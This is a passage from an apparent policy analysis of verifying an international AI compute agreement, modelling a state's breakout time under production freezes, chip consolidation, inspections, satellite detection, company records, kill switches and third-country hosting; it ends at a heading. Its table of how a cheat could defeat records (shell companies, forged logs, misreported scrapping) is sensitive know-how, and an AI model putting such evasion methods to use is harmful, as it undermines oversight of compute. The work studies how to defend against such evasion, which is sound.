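If idle plants survive, State A can restart them when it decides to break out. It would begin the dangerous run with the chips it has and add new ones as they arrive. If the plants start delivering after R days and then produce r chips a day, the run finishes at the time t that satisfies:

N0 × t + ½ × r × (t − R)² = 293 million chip-days

The second term applies only if t is greater than R. Suppose the plants can deliver 20,000 H100-equivalents a day, about a sixth of the rate at which the world would have added capacity in 2026 if growth had stayed at 3.3-fold a year. The restart times in the table are illustrative and include the time to make the first new chips.

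| State A's chips at the start | No plants left | Restart in 1 year | Restart in 180 days | Restart in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| 1 million | 293 days | 293 days | 247 days | 191 days |
| 100,000 | 2,926 days | 520 days | 341 days | 254 days |

At 4.9 million chips, the plants make no difference because State A would finish before they delivered anything. But they greatly reduce the benefit of a deep cut. Cutting State A from 1 million chips to 100,000 adds more than seven years to its breakout if there are no plants, but only about two months if there are plants that can restart in 90 days. Every time in the table except those in the first row is still well over 60 days, so a prompt response would stop State A, but governments that made deep cuts to gain years of warning would have only months.

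Differences in plant capacity also create a new inequality. Suppose both states are down to 100,000 chips and can restart their plants in 90 days, but State B's plants produce only 500,000 chips a year. State B's breakout would take about 665 days and State A's 254, a difference of more than 400 days. Negotiators who wanted to close that gap would have to limit production capacity as well as chips.

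The location of the plants may matter as much as their size. The United States relies heavily on plants in Taiwan, which it could not restart without Taiwanese cooperation, while China could reopen its own plants alone. A freeze could therefore leave the state with fewer chips in the better position to resume production. Restarts should also become harder with time, because chipmaking depends on the knowledge of thousands of employees, who would find other jobs. Better designs could have the opposite effect, as Iran's advanced centrifuges did, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research into more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them. Parties could also remove the lithography machines or dismantle the plants under supervision. That would make a restart very slow, but governments that hope to resume AI development would be reluctant to agree.

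## Moving chips into monitored facilities

Consolidation means moving chips into a small number of declared facilities open to monitoring. Caps, retirement and production freezes slow a breakout by leaving a state with fewer chips, whereas consolidation lets other states respond faster. State A keeps all 10 million of its chips and could still complete the dangerous run in 29 days, but inspectors already watching the chips would notice the run earlier, so other states could stop it sooner. If monitoring cuts the response time from 60 days to 20, State A's margin rises from −31 days to +9.

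### Where the 40 days come from

Monitoring speeds up some parts of the response more than others. The split below is illustrative:

| Step | Scattered, unmonitored chips | Consolidated, monitored chips |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the change | 25 days | 1 day |
| Confirm what it means | 15 days | 4 days |
| Agree on a response | 12 days | 12 days |
| Stop the run | 8 days | 3 days |
| Total | 60 days | 20 days |

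Most of the time saved comes from noticing the change sooner. Inspectors with power meters and cameras could see within a day that a data center had stopped serving its customers. Stopping the run is also faster when other states know where the chips are. But leaders still need 12 days to agree on a response, which is now more than half the total time. If they took 22 days, State A's margin would be negative again.

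Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, an accused party must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council then calls for a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site), the party must admit inspectors within 24 hours. However, the council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory.

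Consolidation lengthens both margins by 40 days, so it does not narrow the gap between them. It helps State B because only State A's margin was below zero. It would also make a later cut less costly for State A. With a 20-day response, State A could keep about 5.85 million chips instead of 3.25 million and still meet the 30-day floor. The difference is worth about $80 billion at the 2025 price.

Monitoring equipment costs much less than that. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo about Plan A, estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that verification would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. For a site like the one in Inner Mongolia, that would be $6 million to $64 million.

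A nine-day margin would not last long. At the recent world growth rate, State A would have 14.6 million chips in under four months, enough to finish the run in 20 days. If the compute needed for dangerous capabilities kept falling threefold a year, that alone would erase the margin almost as quickly. Consolidation therefore needs to be combined with a cap or a production freeze, and probably with limits on research too.

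Moving chips into monitored facilities could speed up a breakout. If State A can use only a quarter of its scattered chips in one run, its margin is already +57 days with the slow response. Bringing the chips together might let it use half. Its breakout would then take 59 days, and its margin with a 20-day response would be +39 days, 18 days worse than before. The draft limits this risk by leaving large data centers, which already hold most of the chips, where they are.

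### Watching a declared site

The draft would use inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and meters for power, heat and network traffic to check what chips are doing. Operators would also declare what work their chips do, and inspectors would have some of it rerun to see whether the results matched. Baker and colleagues point out that security cameras are already standard in data centers. Inspectors could check the cameras on site for tampering and the building for undeclared rooms.

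MIRI's working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a more detailed record. Its system would identify each forward pass, a single step in running a model, and record which hardware ran it and when. Several independent trusted computers would repeat some of the work. Inspectors could then check whether chips were training or running a model, and whether they were using only approved models. If the system worked as designed, inspectors should quickly detect a switch from inference to a large training run.

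Until such systems are ready, Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors will need to be on site continuously, because chip owners could probably bypass remote monitoring on today's chips.

Armed forces and intelligence agencies would object to foreign inspectors in their data centers. The draft would let sensitive sites rely more on automated checks and less on physical access. This makes the agreement easier to accept, but the response would probably be slower at those sites. If State A kept 2 million chips in lightly monitored military facilities, those chips alone could complete the dangerous run in 146 days. That leaves time to respond, though less if State A added chips from elsewhere. Other parties might also think the exemption is unfair.

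### What the MIRI draft requires

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the draft by Scher and colleagues calls for consolidation. It limits each set of chips outside declared facilities to 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, work together on a job, or share connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than ordinary internet service. Smaller sets could stay outside, but owners could not combine them or move them from site to site to avoid monitoring.

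These clusters would have to be in declared facilities within 120 days, the same deadline as for the register. After that, an owner would need to give the 14 days' notice and get approval from the treaty's technical body before moving chips, and inspectors could watch the move. In an emergency, the owner could move the chips first and report the move as soon as possible.

The facilities also have to be easy to reach. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to get to any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If a country had too many sites to monitor, the technical body could order it to merge some of them. AI chips would be kept apart from ordinary computers where possible, so that inspectors had less unrelated activity to interpret.

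Companies would still own their chips. A large data center could remain privately owned, with monitoring added, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Consolidation is much easier to accept than destruction because the chips could keep earning money from permitted work.

The 120-day deadline may be unrealistic for small clusters. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe a staged timetable that takes much longer:

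| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | When monitoring or registration should be in place |
|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 |
| More than 1,000 | Day 10 |
| More than 100 | Day 100 |
| More than 16 | Year 2 |

Starting with the largest sites makes sense because they are the easiest to find and hold most of the chips. If they held 90 percent of State A's stock, the other million chips would need 293 days to complete the dangerous run, so registering them slowly would do little harm at first. But a staged approach gives governments more time to hide chips. Moving chips could also take longer than registering them, since the receiving facilities may need more power and cooling.

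### Is 16 chips too low?

The threshold of 16 H100s is based on training time. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would pass 10^22 FLOP, the level at which runs need approval, in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the prohibited 10^24. A prohibited run would therefore be impractical for an owner outside the monitoring system. Few individuals own that many AI chips, so the rule also wouldn't affect most hobbyists.

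One critic of the draft calculated that 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of the time, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Those runs had not caused a catastrophe, so the critic thought the rule could be looser. If algorithms became ten times more efficient and 50 years were an acceptable wait, owners could have about 64 H100s. A defender of the draft replied that 8-bit training is about twice as fast, and that the draft limits training to 10^24 FLOP, 500 times lower than the critic's figure. The two therefore disagree mainly about how much training is dangerous.

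The critic also allows for only a tenfold gain from better algorithms, which would take about two years if efficiency kept improving threefold a year. After less than six years at that rate, 16 H100s could match a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP by training for two years. The case for a higher threshold is strong if the treaty's research restrictions work, but if they fail, even 16 chips will eventually be too many.

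In the example, where the dangerous run takes 10^28 FLOP, a cluster of 16 chips would need about 50,000 years to finish it and a cluster of 100 would need about 8,000, so neither is a threat alone. A low threshold matters more as protection against many small clusters working together. To assemble the 4.9 million chips that bring its margin to zero, State A would need about 306,000 clusters of 16 chips or 49,000 clusters of 100.

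A threshold of 100 chips would still make that kind of breakout very awkward, and inspectors would have a better chance of enforcing it. Scher and colleagues expect a threshold of 16 to be challenging to enforce, because clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. They still consider lowering the threshold to eight if necessary.

### Finding undeclared sites

A short response time at declared sites helps little if a state can complete a breakout elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody has tried to hide them, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. Scher and colleagues also think intelligence services could probably find sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

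Satellites can spot a computing site mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts of electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat, so it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. These look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square meters. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 has no distinctive feature that a satellite could see.

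The 10,000 figure depends on a single open analysis, Joshua Clymer's test of a data center classifier. The classifier found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The largest of those four used 3.2 megawatts, so the test included nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. The method's real limit could therefore be anywhere from roughly 3,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about.

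Electricity records can help inspectors find data centers, which draw a lot of power day and night. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, though Koopmanschap and Barten give a range of 335 to 1,325 from the same research. Inspectors could plausibly check them all over time. But between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers use more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, and millions of other businesses use similar amounts of power. The MIRI draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so inspectors would have to save them for sites already under suspicion from other evidence.

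Some of that evidence could come from people and paperwork. Baker and colleagues suggest using information from companies that supply data centers, since a large site needs a lot of specialized equipment besides chips. Sales records are also useful, but they don't always show which building the chips are in. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to an owner, but its public catalog of data centers covers only about 15 percent of them. The catalog includes only large facilities, so a full search would find more.

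All of these estimates assume that a site's owner is not trying to hide it. With deliberate concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. How much this matters depends on how much compute is dangerous:

| H100-equivalents at one site | Detection if not hidden | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^28 FLOP |
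|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very likely | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | Likely | 3 days | 293 days | 80 years |
| 1,000 | Uncertain | 29 days | 8 years | 801 years |
| 100 | Unlikely | 293 days | 80 years | 8,011 years |

A single hidden site of 100,000 chips would take years to finish a training run of 10^28 FLOP, which would give investigators years to find it. The same site could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in a month. The MIRI draft sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP, which a site too small for satellites to recognize could exceed in weeks, although a single violation at that scale would probably not be dangerous with today's algorithms.

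More efficient chips could also make secret sites harder to detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a site using 10 megawatts could hold around 100,000 H100-equivalents in five years. These efficiency gains would matter much less if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, because a secret site would then have to use older, less efficient ones.

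### What a covert project could divert

The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that a competent covert Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's AI compute. The group thinks the US figure is probably similar but has studied it less closely. Both figures are for a serious attempt, which the group thinks may be unlikely from either government.

Half a percent of the world total at the end of 2025 would be about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Plan A's scenario puts the world total at about 200 million by the start of 2029, and half a percent of that is a million, as many as State B's entire stock. That growth would cut the time a hidden project needs for the dangerous run from eight years to 293 days.

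Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 chips smuggled to China and found evidence of nearly 300,000 in indictments and investigative reporting. These figures are not directly comparable to a diversion of 100,000 chips, because smuggled chips are missing from American records but Chinese companies may be using them openly in data centers that Beijing could declare. A covert project would have to keep its chips secret while foreign inspectors and intelligence agencies searched for them with determination.

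In his interview, Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that governments could declare. The AI Futures Project similarly estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. If both estimates are roughly right, most of the danger in the early years would come from chips whose location everyone knew.

### Expelling the inspectors

A government that wanted those chips for a breakout could expel the inspectors. North Korea did this at its Yongbyon reactor, which it had shut down under a 1994 deal with the United States. In December 2002, it expelled the IAEA inspectors who were monitoring the shutdown. Early the next year, it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted the reactor, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. The United Nations imposed sanctions, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the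 sanctions did not stop the program.

Other governments had almost four years between the expulsion and the test but did not prevent the test. State A would need only 29 days. It would also take over a working cluster, with power, cooling and fast connections already in place.

Expelling inspectors would at least be an obvious warning. If other leaders treated it as proof of a breakout, they could skip the first two steps of the response. The remaining steps would take 15 days, giving State A a margin of +14. But State A might blame a trade dispute or accuse the inspectors of spying, and other leaders would have to judge its intentions just as they lost the ability to monitor its chips. If they took a month to decide and act, they would be too late.

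The MIRI draft's withdrawal rules would not solve this problem, because a state that has decided to break out has no reason to follow them. The rules are stricter than those in earlier treaties. They require a party to give 12 months' notice and to remove its large clusters from its territory or permanently disable them before it leaves. The draft also authorizes other parties to use sabotage, seizure or military force as a last resort. Consolidated sites would be easy to target, but few governments would want to attack a large nuclear power. Several safeguards could make the chips harder to use after an expulsion.

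Remote shutdown would let other parties disable the chips without entering the building. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches, and Plan A would give the rival control of some of them. The switches have to work even if the owner, who has the chips and many engineers, tries to disable them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that security features able to resist capable states would take two to five years to develop, and they think adding them to existing chips could take another one or two years.

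A better version might be a license that expires unless several parties renew it. If they didn't renew it, the chips would stop without anyone sending a shutdown order. Suppose each license lasts seven days and State A needs 30 days from the start of the run to break the lock. State A could do seven days of the run before its chips stopped, then complete the rest once it had broken the lock. The breakout would take 52 days instead of 29.

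State A might refuse because a false alarm, a hacker or a hostile government could switch off AI services across its economy. It has ten times as many chips as State B, so it would have more to lose from such a system. The two states would therefore argue as much about who could refuse a renewal as about the technology.

Splitting the chips among separate sites would keep State A from seizing one large cluster. If no site had more than 100,000 chips, State A would need 100 sites, and any one of them would take eight years to finish the dangerous run alone. To finish quickly, State A would have to connect them. If slow links halved the chips' efficiency, the breakout would take 59 days. However, inspectors would have more sites to watch, and better methods of distributed training could recover much of the lost speed. A state might also seize all its sites at once if they were on its own territory,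 which is one reason some proposals would put them abroad.

Removing components is the simplest safeguard because it uses existing technology. The AI Futures Project suggests removing the fast network that connects racks of chips during training and limiting the speed of the ordinary network. If each rack could send only 10 megabytes per second, sending one full update to a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters would take more than a day, and training requires very many updates. Better methods of distributed training would weaken this safeguard too.

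If State A needed the 45 days assumed earlier to reinstall the network, its breakout would take 74 days. The table compares the safeguards after an expulsion, using the same illustrative assumptions:

| Safeguard | State A's breakout | Margin with a 20-day response | Margin with a 60-day response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 days | +9 days | −31 days |
| Seven-day licenses | 52 days | +32 days | −8 days |
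| Separated sites | 59 days | +39 days | −1 day |
| Fast network removed | 74 days | +54 days | +14 days |

Removing the network is the only option that keeps the margin positive if the response still takes 60 days, so it would give State B some protection even if other governments hesitated as they did over North Korea. But if State A had spare equipment and could restore the network in 20 days instead of 45, its breakout would take 49 days and the margin with a 60-day response would be −11 days.

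## Verification through the few companies that own most chips

A handful of companies own most AI chips in the United States, and they already keep records of what they buy, where they install it and who uses it. An agreement could require them to share those records, so inspectors could learn a great deal about the country's chips before visiting any data centers. That might make the United States easier to check than China. Although China has far fewer chips, outsiders know much less about who holds them.

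### Who owns the chips

The largest owners are hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly in chips it designs itself, called TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

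Koopmanschap and Barten take their world total of 20.2 million from the same data. They call the units chips, but they are H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's total in that unit is also about 20 million. Its estimates for the five hyperscalers, the cloud company CoreWeave and the AI developer xAI add up to the 15.7 million that Koopmanschap and Barten list as traced to an owner. An inspector counting physical chips would find a different number. For example, CoreWeave's 852,000 H100-equivalents are about 520,000 chips.

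| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25 percent |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | 9.3 million | 46 percent |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4 percent |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3 percent |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | 1.12 million | Just over 5 percent |
| All others | 3.36 million | 17 percent |

The total has grown a lot since then. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60 or so largest AI data centers, some still under construction in July 2026, represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of the world's deployed compute, which implies a total of about 44 million. The list of owners is also changing. Anthropic has rented nearly all its chips, but it has ordered $21 billion worth of Google's TPUs to own. If it receives the full gigawatt planned for 2026,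 it will own about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than all Chinese companies had at the end of 2025.

The "15.7 million traced" figure is an estimate, not a count of serial numbers, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that such estimates mostly start from NVIDIA's revenue. NVIDIA says that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center sales. Epoch AI divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what each company spends on equipment. In April 2026 it found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from the "other" category, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records. In the example, that error would be as large as State B's entire stock. Public accounts are a good guide to which companies inspectors should question, but a treaty would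 need the companies' own inventories.

### What company records can show

An inspector would begin with the sellers. NVIDIA and its few competitors know how many chips they have sold, though many go first to server makers, which build them into machines and ship them to the final buyer. Delivery records from both should match the buyer's asset register. The chips in the register should in turn match the electricity its data centers use and the computing time it bills to customers. Each record has a different weakness:

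| Record | Who holds it | What it could reveal | How a cheat might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and deliveries | Chipmakers and server makers | Chips bought but never declared | Buying through shell companies |
| Asset register | The owner, and lenders if the chips secure a loan | Chips that have left a site | Reporting working chips as scrapped |
| Power use | The owner, its landlord and the utility | Fewer or more chips than declared | Running other equipment in place of missing chips |
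| Usage and billing logs | The cloud company | Chips switched from customers to one large job | Forging the logs |
| Customer checks | The cloud company | One customer renting through many accounts | Using front companies |
| Staff | Employees of all these companies | Missing chips or secret projects | Confining the secret to loyal people |

CoreWeave shows how well such records can agree, even when an outsider checks them. When it prepared to sell shares in 2025, it disclosed that it had 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts of power at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later. The increase of 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts works out to 1,472 watts per chip, within about 1 percent of the figure Epoch AI calculated separately from the hardware's specifications. For 2025, CoreWeave reported only its power, which rose to 850 megawatts. Epoch AI used this and NVIDIA's sales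 mix to estimate that CoreWeave had about 497,000 chips in operation by the end of the year. At typical rental prices, those chips would have brought in $4.93 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

If CoreWeave had secretly moved 50,000 H100s elsewhere, its data centers would have used about 74 megawatts less than its register implied, a gap of almost 9 percent. An inspector would probably notice that. Moving 5,000 would leave a gap of less than 1 percent, which could easily be mistaken for measurement error. Inspectors would need to count serial numbers on site to catch diversions of that size.

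Power records also don't cover chips that haven't been plugged in. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents of compute were in operation at the end of 2025, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to use. About 4 million more would have been in trucks, warehouses and unfinished buildings. Inspectors would have to rely on delivery records and the register for these chips.

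Most published proposals use only some of this evidence. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations and five require reports on how companies use their compute. Only two require cloud companies to check their customers, and only two use financial intelligence, which could help expose shell companies.

### Few owners, quick breakouts

Concentrated ownership makes chips easier to count, but also makes a breakout easier to organize. With 5 million H100-equivalents, Google could finish the example's dangerous run in about 59 days, just inside the 60-day response time. This is an extreme case, because Google would have to take every chip away from its customers and its own products. But a government that wanted to break out would need only two or three companies, and it could probably order them to cooperate. It could also order them to falsify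 their records, in which case matching records would prove very little.

Customers would be harder to silence. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and OpenAI about 1.7 million, though they owned very few of them. If their cloud providers took back the chips, both companies would know at once, and so would the many people who use their products. Other states would then have a source of warning that does not depend on inspectors. This warning is less reliable when companies use their own chips. Meta, which Epoch AI notes has no cloud division, could move chips from its own services to a secret training run without breaking a contract.

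The companies named in the records may not be the ones using the chips. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, two investment and development companies, Crusoe and Blue Owl, own the site, Oracle reportedly buys the computing equipment, and OpenAI uses it. Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out to its own customers. An owner in such a chain may not know what its chips are doing, so inspectors would have to follow the contracts to the company that runs the jobs.

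### Chips outside the largest companies

Inspectors who questioned only the seven named companies would miss the 3.36 million H100-equivalents in the "other" category. Together these could complete the dangerous run in 87 days, but only if a great many owners conspired. Epoch AI counts at least dozens of smaller cloud companies, sometimes called neoclouds, and CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined.

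The more realistic danger is that small companies pass chips on to someone else. Most of the chips smuggled to China appear to have gone through server makers or smaller cloud companies in Asia. In 2026, American prosecutors accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending at least $500 million worth of NVIDIA servers to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered. A treaty could make it routine to compare orders with installed chips. Epoch AI assumes that the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI did not resell chips this way. That is plausible, since these companies have much to lose, but inspectors would want to test it.

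Chips owned by governments leave fewer commercial records. AMD's MI300A chip, for example, goes mainly to scientific computing centers such as the American national laboratories, and Epoch AI can only count it under "other". A military cluster has no paying customers or shareholders, so the chipmaker's sales records may be the best evidence that it exists. Government-backed projects outside the United States are a larger group. NVIDIA calls them "sovereign AI" and earned 15 percent of its data center revenue from them in 2025, mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Companies own most of these chips, but if their countries had not joined the agreement, nobody could compel them to disclose their records.

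Chip owners also rent to customers across borders. Oracle rents chips outside China to ByteDance, so an ownership register would list them as American although a Chinese company decides what they do. Counting them toward the owner's total makes sense as long as the owner can cut off the customer. In other cases, a Chinese company leases only a building abroad and fills it with its own chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry, expects such overseas leasing to double between 2026 and 2029 and approach 4 gigawatts. If today's 2 gigawatts were all filled with AI chips as densely as Abilene is, they would hold about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A treaty would therefore have to make companies declare their chips in every country and give inspectors access to the landlords' records too.

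### What outsiders know about China's chips

China's industry is less transparent at almost every step. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the country's data center capacity, but it is private and files no annual report with American regulators. Several of the largest companies that lease it space are also private. Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ 15-fold. Their own count is more than 24 gigawatts across 1,000 facilities and 60 operators, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. Both figures include ordinary data centers as well as those for AI.

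The market is still concentrated enough that inspectors could start with a few large companies. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are publicly traded and publish their spending. ByteDance rents nearly all its data center space, so inspectors could check its chip register against its landlords' power bills. But state-owned telecom companies hold a third of national capacity, and a government planning a breakout could tell those companies what to report.

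Sales records are also getting weaker as evidence. While China bought its chips from NVIDIA, outsiders could estimate the number from an American company's accounts. Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook NVIDIA as China's main source of AI computing power in 2025. Epoch AI's count of Huawei chips relies on analysts' estimates and press reports. It assumes that Huawei sold everything it made, mostly in China, and does not try to identify the buyers.

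Smuggled chips are a further gap in the register. By Epoch AI's estimates, they may outnumber the roughly 400,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese customers have officially bought from NVIDIA since 2022. A Chinese company that declared smuggled chips might lose them or expose its suppliers to prosecution in the United States, so an agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips that owners declare by a deadline. The US government would dislike rewarding people who broke its export laws, but without an amnesty many of these chips would stay off the register.

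### What this does to a bargain

Inspectors can verify a larger share of the leader's chips than of its rival's, but the difference is smaller when measured in number of chips. Suppose company records leave inspectors unsure about 5 percent of State A's 10 million chips and 50 percent of State B's 1 million. In both cases, 500,000 chips could be missing, enough to complete the dangerous run in about 585 days. State A's better published accounts alone would give State B no reason to feel safer than State A does.

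State B's secrecy is also less dangerous while its stock is small. With 500,000 hidden chips on top of its declared million, it would need 195 days to break out, leaving a margin of +135 days. But if it later grew to the 3.25 million chips that the 30-day floor allows and hid another 50 percent, its breakout would take 60 days and the margin would fall to zero. State A could therefore accept a rough count at first and insist on better records before State B was allowed to expand.

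This suggests a trade in which State A retires chips and State B opens its records. State A's government would have trouble defending a one-sided cut at home, and it could present access to State B's companies as what it got in return. If the deal collapsed, State A could bring chips out of storage, but State B could not take back the information it had shared. State B would therefore be wise to release its records in stages, as State A destroys its chips or otherwise prevents their quick return to use.

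### What the companies would want

All of this depends on the companies, but research on verification has not looked at them closely. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and commercial obstacles out of their analysis, but warn that these may stop verification before technical limits do.

Large companies could afford the inspections. If inspections cost every company $10 million a year, Google would pay about $2 per H100-equivalent, while a cloud company with 5,000 H100-equivalents would pay $2,000 for each, or about 6 percent of the purchase price every year. Scaling the inspections to the number of chips would remove much of this burden, but the smallest owners might still decide to sell their chips.

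Trade secrets are a more serious concern for the large companies. They publish their total investment but rarely say how many AI chips they buy, and a rival who knew the number could guess how large a model they were planning to train. Usage logs are even more sensitive because they show how a company divides its compute between research and paying customers. Baker and colleagues recommend limiting verification to users of thousands of chips and analyzing the data in ways that keep it confidential. Inspectors could also collect chip counts routinely and ask for detailed logs only when the counts and power records disagreed. But logs are the quickest way to notice a breakout, so this extra privacy would leave less time to respond to one.

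A cap would tempt companies to declare less computing capacity than they have, but listed companies also want investors to believe they have plenty. If they had to give inspectors and investors the same audited figure, understating it would hurt their share price.

The largest companies might welcome rules that push chips into big monitored facilities, because they own most of those facilities. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the owner of a small cluster could end up keeping its chips in a competitor's building, where the competitor would control the chips' power supply and could see how heavily they were used. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can concentrate information and power in this way. NVIDIA would probably object to such rules, since it invests in smaller cloud companies partly to avoid depending on a few huge buyers.

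The agreement could avoid some of this by letting small owners move their chips to landlords that rent out space and power but do not develop AI. ByteDance already operates on a very large scale in other companies' buildings. Inspectors would still have fewer sites to watch, and they would get power records from a company with no stake in what the chips were doing.

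## Placing chips in third countries

Third-country hosting places a company's chips in a host country that is neither the company's home state nor that state's rival. The home state would find it harder to seize the chips there than on its own territory. American companies already place chips in the Persian Gulf for commercial reasons, and Plan A would put almost all new American and Chinese compute abroad. Whether hosting slows a breakout depends on what the home state, the host and the rival can each do with the chips.

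### Four powers over a chip

At home, a state and its companies usually have complete control of their chips. Abroad, that control splits into four powers, which different parties can hold:

| Power | What the holder can do | Who holds it at an American cloud company's site in the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Sell the chips and keep the income | The American company |
| Physical custody | Guard the building, admit visitors and supply power | Ultimately the host state |
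| Operation | Choose which jobs the chips run | The American company, mostly by remote access |
| Ability to disable | Stop the chips | The company remotely, the host by cutting the power |

Who operates the chips matters most for a breakout, because somebody has to start the forbidden run and keep it going. Ownership matters least, since a company can run chips it doesn't own, as ByteDance does with Oracle's. A state with custody of the chips can eventually take over their operation, but it may need passwords, engineers and spare parts first. The ability to disable chips can make the response to a breakout much faster, though it doesn't help anyone build a forbidden system.

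Chips placed in a third country could shorten the owner's breakout if the owner can keep operating them, the host's if the host can seize them, and the rival's if the rival can take them from the host.

Suppose State A keeps D chips at home and H chips in a host country, which cuts them off on the day the breakout begins. State A needs R days to get the hosted chips working again, either by seizing the site or by bringing the chips home. The run finishes at the time t that satisfies:

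D × t + H × (t − R) = 293 million chip-days

The second term applies only if t is greater than R. With 1 million chips at home and 9 million abroad, the results are:

| Time to regain the hosted chips | State A's breakout | State A's margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 days | −31 days |
| 7 days | 36 days | −24 days |
| 30 days | 56 days | −4 days |
| 90 days | 110 days | +50 days |
| Never regained | 293 days | +233 days |

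State A's margin reaches zero if it needs about 34 days to regain the chips. Transport alone might not take that long. A rack of 72 NVIDIA GB300 chips weighs about 1.4 tonnes and counts as roughly 180 H100-equivalents, so all 9 million H100-equivalents would weigh about 70,000 tonnes, or about 700 loads for a large cargo aircraft. Reinstalling the chips would probably take longer than transporting them, especially if the power and cooling equipment at home had been removed under the treaty.

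The host itself could carry out the dangerous run. If it took over all 9 million chips within a week, it could finish about 40 days after deciding to, which is also too fast for a 60-day response. Spreading the chips among nine hosts would solve this, because any one of them would need about 300 days to finish the run with its share of the chips.

### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a short-lived rule that limited chip exports by country. It let 18 close allies buy advanced chips freely and kept the effective ban on sales to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Most other countries could import about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, or twice that if their governments signed a security agreement with Washington. A country with 50,000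 H100-equivalents would need 16 years to finish the dangerous run.

Approved American cloud companies could install more, but they had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the group of allies. If State A's companies followed the same rule, no such host would have more than 700,000 chips, and a host that seized them all would need well over a year to break out. State A would still have at least 5 million chips at home and could break out in about 59 days or less.

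The rule was meant to protect the American lead, so a treaty between rivals could keep its 7 percent limit but would have to replace the minimum share at home with a maximum. In the example, a maximum of 49 percent would bring State A's margin to zero, as long as State A could not regain the other chips within 60 days.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. No equally broad rule replaced it. Older license requirements stayed in force, the Commerce Department warned companies about diversion and using Huawei's chips, and the government made deals with individual countries.

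### The Gulf data centers

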